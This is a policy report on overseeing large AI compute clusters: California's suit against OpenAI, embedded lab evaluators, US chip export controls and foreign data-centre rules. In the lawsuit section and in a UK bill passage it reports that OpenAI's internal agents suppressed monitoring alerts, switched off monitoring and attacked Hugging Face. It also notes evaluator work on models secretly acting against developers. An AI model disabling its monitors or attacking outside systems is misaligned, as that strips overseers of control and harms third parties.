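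CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes Bonta's claims of public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, a general business statute. He did not base the case mainly on SB 53, the state's new AI law, likely because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. No one is known to have died or suffered bodily injury in the breach, and the damage is unlikely to have approached $1 billion.

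Another allegation in the suit fits SB 53 better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state within 15 days if the agents did this by deception, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and materially increased a catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

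California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. It also seeks the profits from the disputed practices and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), $2,500 for each violation. If the state wins, a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests models before release. SB 53 gives no agency that power. OpenAI says that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

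### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could watch a training run in progress and question the people responsible, which neither a quarterly summary nor a test shortly before release allows.

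Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request the removal of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks. Unlike METR, those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct.

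Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

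OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
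- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, but may not publish results about models used only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The limits on contact with staff are probably the most damaging, because an employee with a serious concern might well keep quiet under them. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages.

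OpenAI answers that it expects to deepen the access over time and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. Thezvi accepts that the four projects are worthwhile, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They had been closely involved with the report on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. They have had a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their criticism.

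METR's earlier work at Anthropic indicates how useful outside access can be. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems that automate AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Its objections included a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. A later METR investigation estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers could not check how likely the acceleration was to continue.

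None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a run. METR will examine one run that it and OpenAI have agreed on, so its work will not show whether OpenAI has another run under way on a different cluster.

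## How do export controls govern clusters outside the United States?

A developer with more than one cluster may well have one abroad, where the US government has more control over the hardware than it does at home. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before advanced chips reach a foreign data centre. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required a licence before such a data centre supplies a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. BIS considers who will get the computing, but has no role in judging whether a model trained with it is safe.

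### How US law follows a chip

An export sends an item from the United States to another country. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Thailand. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within the same foreign country. In each case the supplier needs a licence if BIS restricts the destination, the user or the intended use (the "end use"). BIS may review applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial.

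Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. But BIS claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule for advanced chips applies worldwide and still covers a chip after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

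Export controls depend on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Since November 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement covers such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

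A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies from restricted countries rented remote access to chips in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an older control applied if the restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 45% of a foreign site of any size.

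### National caps, Gulf deals and sales to China

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of clusters directly. In January 2025 it published the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for 18 allies and partners. For many other countries, BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications up to a national cap. US and allied companies could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

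Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The caps never limited any cluster, and BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

Trump preferred to negotiate with individual countries, starting in the Gulf. The older controls, which he kept, already required licences for most of the Middle East, so his administration could attach conditions to those licences. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its security rules more closely with those of the United States and to prevent US technology from being diverted. That November the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in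 Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which Commerce described only in general terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that suppliers to the Emirates now need a licence under the November 2026 rule unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

The administration also reopened direct sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the applicant met certain conditions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments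 to China.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The new rule regulates foreign data centres according to whom they serve. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it should make it harder for companies from restricted countries to train advanced models on US chips abroad. Unusually, BIS did not write the rule, and its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council instead. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

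A hypothetical operator in Norway wants to buy more Nvidia chips. It already rents 500 H100s to a French start-up, which is training a model for a Chinese company. The same Chinese company rents 400 more at a second site, in Sweden.

The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the new chips will go to a data centre that gives a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. Both sites in the example are below the limit, at about 7.9 million and 6.3 million. But BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. If the Norwegian and Swedish sites are linked in this way, their total is about 14.2 million and the supplier needs a licence.

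The French start-up's involvement doesn't exempt the operator from the rule. Katten explains that the rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries if they train models for a restricted company, take part in such training or provide models to such a company. The last condition could apply to many ordinary AI businesses with a Chinese client. A supplier therefore has to learn about its customer's customers, and sometimes about the customers of those customers.

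The supplier must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, even if the operator does not want to share its customer list. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. This presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule, because without it a supplier would do best to ask no questions.

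The licensing duty continues after delivery. If an operator had no Chinese customers when the chips arrived but later takes one on, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator itself must get a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that US-owned data centres abroad are not exempt.

Operators that already supplied this much computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk restrictions on future exports. BIS decides applications case by case and has not said how much computing it would approve.

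The rule makes one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content. If the supplier files details with BIS, a Chinese online retailer can rent chips for product suggestions, but not for a system that generates text or images. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by requiring operators that serve recommender systems to get a licence after the 90 days.

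A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal and may add other countries. No licence is needed if the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. A US company that ships its own chips to its own data centre would count as the supplier. Each report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The first reports were due on 1 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

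BIS will therefore be able to keep a running count of new chips at US companies' data centres in these five countries, though the count won't show which jobs the chips run.

The last part of the rule is meant to stop companies from restricted countries having their own AI chips made abroad. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips subject to control, and BIS has left factories and designers fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers in Israel, who can't qualify for the easier "authorised" status.

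### A limit of about 760 chips

TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 without sparsity:

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Both formats give the same result, so a limit in TPP avoids the ambiguity about number formats in BIS's 2024 proposal for domestic clusters.

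| Rule | What it counts | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Computing supplied to a restricted company | 12,000,000 TPP | about 760 |
| Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception (never enforced) | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | 26,900,000 TPP | about 1,700 |
| Proposed domestic reporting rule (never final) | Capacity of a cluster in the United States | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 |

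WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's exception would have. But the two limits measure different things. Under the remote-access control, for example, a Norwegian operator can buy 50,000 chips without a licence if it has no direct or indirect restricted customers.

The proposed domestic limit was at least 65 times as high as the export limit, and technical risk alone can't explain the difference. The domestic rule was meant to address the ability to train the most advanced models, while the export rule is based on the view that a Chinese company's access to computing is itself the risk.

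Whether 760 chips are enough to cause that risk depends on how they are used. At 40% utilisation, they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. They would contribute little to training a leading model, but they could run one, and they could reach 10^23 operations, Biden's threshold for biological models, in about four days.

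A low limit also makes it harder to split an order among operators. At 750 chips per operator, a Chinese company would need more than 130 unconnected operators to assemble 100,000 H100s. It would then have to make the chips work as one machine, which is difficult over ordinary internet connections and might also make the operators "linked" under the rule.

### Legal and practical doubts

The legal basis for the new control is uncertain, though BIS calls it a "logical extension" of existing ones. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS now relies on its authority over the chip, arguing that a new kind of customer changes the chip's end use. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips knowing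 who will use them, and weaker when a foreign operator signs a new customer for machines it has owned for years, because neither the chips' location nor their owner changes. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which prohibition existing operators would break if they kept serving their customers without a licence.

BIS also has limited means of forcing a foreign operator to comply. Its main leverage is its control over the operator's next order of chips, which matters much more to a company that is expanding. BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing for the whole country.

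Private contracts may help enforce export controls. Katten advises operators to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. It also advises lenders to add export-control checks to their loan terms. Dechert warns lenders that a missing licence could reduce a site's revenue and the value of their collateral. Lenders to foreign data centres therefore have a financial reason to ask who the customers are, unlike the lenders to Colossus 2.

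The rule appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, so a Chinese company could seemingly still rent it over the internet. Biden's planned reports on foreign cloud customers would not have prevented this. The remote-access control also doesn't apply when a company from an unrestricted country trains a dangerous model for its own purposes.

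### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed shows how slowly export enforcement can work, even against a large buyer. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg estimate, based on trade records, that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and reports that it rented much of this to Alibaba. At the $35,000 per chip that Pilz and colleagues estimated for the first Colossus, that would buy about 130,000 chips, but the real number could be quite different because Megaspeed may have bought other models at other prices.

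US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month.

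Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. This sequence does not prove that Nvidia influenced the transfer, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are now examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family affected his decisions.

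On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence for US-controlled goods. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for all seven. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, which is a lower standard than proof that they had. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the others, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a unit of Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues, but the department had not charged Megaspeed when BIS listed the company.

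Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not yet listed Megaspeed and asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS had not added any company to the list since October 2025. By the time it listed Megaspeed, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to the company for 17 months. The listing can block further purchases, but it doesn't recover the chips Megaspeed already has.

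The listing of Megaspeed is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an entry to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the entry would therefore do almost nothing to stop purchases of Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan. BIS rejected this, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about advanced chips, because its worldwide rule covers them without the label. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the omission mainly matters for less powerful chips.

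If the equipment stayed in Southeast Asia and Alibaba only rented it, this may have been lawful before November 2026, depending on Alibaba's share of each site. The new rule requires a licence for such large rentals, without anyone having to prove smuggling. This seems inconsistent with the H200 approvals, since a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence to rent Alibaba 760 chips, even though Commerce had approved the direct sale of 75,000 to the company.

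### What Congress may add

Several bills would put stricter limits into law, where a president could not easily reverse them:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its latest version, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment.

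In November lawmakers circulated revised text from all three for the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. In early December 2026 it was unconfirmed whether the final bill includes them. If the remote-access ban became law, it would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority, but it would also remove the agency's discretion to license large rentals of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies.

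President Trump has also proposed barring US companies from building AI data centres abroad, but it is unconfirmed whether an order or bill has followed. A ban would conflict with the November rule, which makes it easier for US companies than for local ones to bring chips into the five countries. It would also keep future clusters out of BIS's monthly reports.

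## What do governments outside the United States require of such facilities?

A country that hosts a cluster can set its own conditions, regardless of which licences the chips needed to get there. In Europe and Asia, these conditions mostly concern a site's electricity, water and protection against attack. No data-centre rule in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Malaysia or Singapore appears to require operators to report which models their machines train. Whether China has such a rule is unconfirmed. Some of the most relevant measures were still bills or plans at the start of December 2026.

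### Energy and water reports in the European Union

The EU already collects yearly reports from fairly small data centres. Article 12 of its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers sites whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kW, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. At 1.42 kW per H100, 500 kW is enough for about 350 chips, whereas the US government's abandoned plan for reporting clusters had a threshold of 50,000 chips or more.

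Operators must report the site's name, municipality, owner, floor area and installed power. They must also report the past year's electricity and water use, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. In 2024 the Commission set up a European database for these reports and asked for more figures, including server and storage capacity. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due every 15 May.

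The directive requires operators to publish the basic information but lets them withhold trade secrets. The Commission's 2024 regulation keeps the database's figures for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only its totals for each country and for the EU. National governments set the penalties. It is unconfirmed how complete the operators' filings are and whether any government has fined an operator for failing to file.

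Data traffic is the only item that indicates what the machines do, and it does so only weakly. A site that only trains models may exchange little data with the outside world, but sending text answers to users doesn't take much bandwidth either.

In principle, officials could compare a site's yearly energy consumption with the training energy that developers must record under the AI Act. But developers do not have to record the cluster's location, so officials might first have to ask them where the training took place. If it took place outside the EU, officials would have no energy return to compare.

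### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (COM(2026)502), which is mainly meant to get more of these facilities built in the EU. According to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the proposal responds to a shortage of computing capacity and a dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers.

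Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* says the EU aims to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, at a cost of about €200 billion, most of it private money. It puts current capacity at roughly 10 GW. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone has almost a tenth of that.

Developers would have to meet sustainability conditions to get faster permits and priority grid connections. Sites with European-made chips or lower energy use could also pay less for the network. Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans* reports that the European Data Centre Association, an industry body, hopes authorities will use the existing energy returns to identify qualifying projects. Operators would then have a good reason to file their returns, but also a reason to make the figures look better than they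 are.

The proposal's rules on "sovereign" cloud services come closest to overseeing the computing itself. They would steer public bodies towards providers that meet set levels of protection from foreign control. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes four such levels. The two members of parliament leading the work on the act want accredited auditors to check providers' claims, because they fear that providers would otherwise seek whichever label is easiest to get. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on technology that "someone else can switch off". Such an audit would examine who controls a service and would have little reason to examine what its customers train.

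The two members presented their draft report on 11 November, but Parliament has not yet adopted it as its position. National governments must also agree to the act. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption and notes that the proposal leaves many thresholds open, including whether computing for training would face different requirements from other cloud services. According to the European Parliament briefing, companies and groups mostly from outside the EU object that the proposal discriminates against foreign providers.

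### The United Kingdom's bill

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (SDxCentral, 2025). This gave them closer support from the security services but didn't bring them under the country's cybersecurity regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do that. The bill was still not law on 28 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December.

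Coverage depends on "rated IT load", the power supply to a site's installed computing equipment. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives a threshold of 1 MW for most data centres and 10 MW for those a company runs only for its own needs. These loads could power about 700 and 7,000 H100s respectively. A developer that trained its own models in its own building might claim the higher threshold, but any cluster near the size of Colossus 1 would exceed both many times over. Foreign operators are covered if they provide the service in Britain.

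The regulator would be Ofcom, which already oversees broadcasting and telecoms. The original bill gave the job jointly to Ofcom and the technology ministry, but in February 2026 the minister proposed making Ofcom the sole regulator, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). An opposition MP said in the same debate that Ofcom and other regulators had described difficulty recruiting.

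In the UK, operators would have to register with Ofcom, supply specified information, take proportionate security measures and report significant incidents, according to a government factsheet. They would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would also have to warn customers who had probably been harmed by an incident. Whether Ofcom would publish any of this information is unconfirmed.

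These duties are about keeping a data centre secure and running. If a tenant's AI agents used chips there to attack a company elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the landlord might not have to report it, because its own systems would be unharmed.

The government tried to fill part of this gap with an amendment on AI, which it tabled on 19 October. Published accounts disagree about how far the clause goes:

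- Miller, in *Cyber security*, a comment piece by a businessman whose firm monitors its own AI agents, describes a power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost "oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.
- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. If a data centre or an energy company used a model, its developer could count as a "critical supplier".

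Both are opinion pieces, and both may be right about different parts of the clause. Much will depend on the later regulations and consultation that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* mentions. Even on Smith's reading, the law covers the developer because British infrastructure relies on its model, so it probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model used only inside the company.

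Some MPs wanted a much stronger power over data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs supported. It would have let a minister close a data centre, or shut down an AI system inside it, in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. They could have challenged an order in the High Court, and would have had to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

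The government did not endorse Sobel's proposal. It also resisted a similar one in the House of Lords, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq. That reply has some merit, because a British shutdown power could not stop a model running in Texas. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. The power would have been more useful against a dangerous system that someone was running or training in Britain, which was the case its supporters had in mind.

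The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he made this one of four aims for an international agreement. He did not propose it as a duty under the bill.

### State planning in China

China's government plans where large data centres should go. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and three other bodies approved the last of eight national computing hubs under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme. The programme steers new sites towards western provinces, which have more land and renewable power. It also limits the electricity used for cooling and other overheads. In the western hubs, a site's total power should be at most 1.2 times that of its computing equipment.

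Under measures that the NDRC issued in 2023, a construction project that would use at least 5 million kWh of electricity a year also had to pass an energy review before work began. That is an average of about 570 kW, close to the EU's reporting threshold. Unlike a European official who receives an energy return, the Chinese reviewer can stop the project. Whether the same threshold still applied in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

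Chinese officials have also tried to influence which chips data centres use. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That November, Reuters cited unnamed sources as saying that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if a site was less than 30% complete. If the report is accurate, the Chinese government controls domestic clusters in a way that neither the EU nor the UK has sought to. This may also help explain why the Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government approved for Chinese buyers had not shipped by May 2026, although US conditions could explain that too.

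Outsiders cannot confirm how consistently officials enforce such instructions, whether private companies also receive them, or whether planners know which jobs run at each site. Local governments and state-owned companies are closely involved in many projects, so officials may learn a good deal informally. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not fill any gap in officials' knowledge, because they exclude models that developers have not offered to the public.

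### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Of these governments, only Malaysia's has announced that it will ask data centres how many AI chips they have. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) they import. He also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it, as The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports.

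Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres don't have to name their users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to move advanced US chips out of the country, but the government has no record of the chips that arrive, so officials have little chance of noticing when some leave.

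Johari has since narrowed the plan. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only those GPUs that fall under US export controls. An operator could apparently leave a cluster of Chinese-made chips off the register, however large the cluster is. The register will therefore help Malaysia show Washington where American chips are, but it won't measure how much computing the country hosts.

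A chip count would not measure that either, since newer models do several times the work of older ones. Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, noted that the minister had not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. It argued that power figures could show a large mismatch with declared imports, but not the number of chips. Because of BIS's new monthly reports, the US government may soon know more than the Malaysian government does about new chips at American companies' data centres in Malaysia.

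Power figures also need careful definition. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), but the newspaper's earlier article on smuggling put capacity at 1.4 GW, about 6% of that. The larger figure presumably includes future construction, because only 55 of the 117 have started operating. Johari also plans to charge sites for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use, which should discourage them from overstating their needs.

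The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre disclosure bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The trade ministry has started to gather information on data-centre customers, but it had no details of those based in China when Johari answered questions in late November. People in the industry estimate that the Chinese market uses about half of the country's data-centre capacity.

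The ministry's ignorance is easier to understand in the case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which BIS blacklisted in November. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba inside a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) includes YTL's response that it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity, and that claims it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". If The New York Times is right, the landlord, the company running the chips and the company using them were all different, so an official who asked only YTL might not have learned that Alibaba was involved.

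Malaysia's response also depended heavily on Washington. On 12 November Johari said he did not see which law he could use to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs and had not cleared the company. After the blacklisting, the country's investment agency prepared to advise all data centres not to host or serve the listed companies. By then the police were also investigating, but it is unconfirmed what they were investigating.

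### A licence in Singapore

Singapore will require large data centres to obtain a licence. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore.

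The licence is meant to improve security, resilience and energy efficiency. Operators may also face action if they fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised. A government willing to enforce those promises could, in principle, also enforce a promise about how a data centre will use its chips. No such licence condition has been confirmed, nor has the date on which the first licences take effect.

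### Why nobody asks what the machines train

A host government may see no need to ask what a data centre's customers are working on. The jobs, tax revenue and strain on the grid are local, but the finished model can be sent anywhere in the world. Strict questioning could also lead investors to choose a neighbouring country. In Malaysia, data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of all approved investment in the first nine months of 2026.

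Many of these rules apply to the operator of the building, which in a shared data centre may be only a landlord. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Jakarta Post, says these landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the computing, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A rule about training would therefore have to apply to the company that runs the chips.

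The table gives what each government learns, or would learn, through its rules for facilities. It leaves out separate laws on AI models.

| | Power | Chips | Owners | Customers | Workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (energy reporting in force) | Yearly use, for sites from 500 kW | Server capacity, but no count of AI chips | Owner and operator | No | No |
| UK (bill, not law on 28 November 2026) | Rated load decides who is covered | No known duty | Operator | No known duty to list them | Possibly, after an AI incident |
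| China (planning and energy review) | Expected use, before construction | Reported pressure on purchases; reporting unconfirmed | Company behind the project | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Malaysia (planned for 2027 at the earliest) | Electricity use | Number of US-controlled GPUs | Operator and large cloud companies | Ministry has begun to collect | None announced |
| Singapore (passed October 2026) | Efficiency rules; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Licence holder | Unconfirmed | None announced |

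## How much do cluster builders depend on their suppliers, and could suppliers act as overseers?

The largest clusters depend on a handful of suppliers, and a builder would need years to replace most of them. A supplier can ask a customer questions that a host government doesn't, and it can refuse to deliver. But the suppliers that are hardest to replace see little of what their products do. Those that see the most would have to police the customers who pay them.

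### From the lithography machine to the transformer

The shares below date mostly from 2025. The times are rough estimates for a builder that lost the leading supplier.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 60% of all AI computing sold; Google and Amazon, much of the rest | A year or more to switch to an existing rival chip, two to three years to design one |
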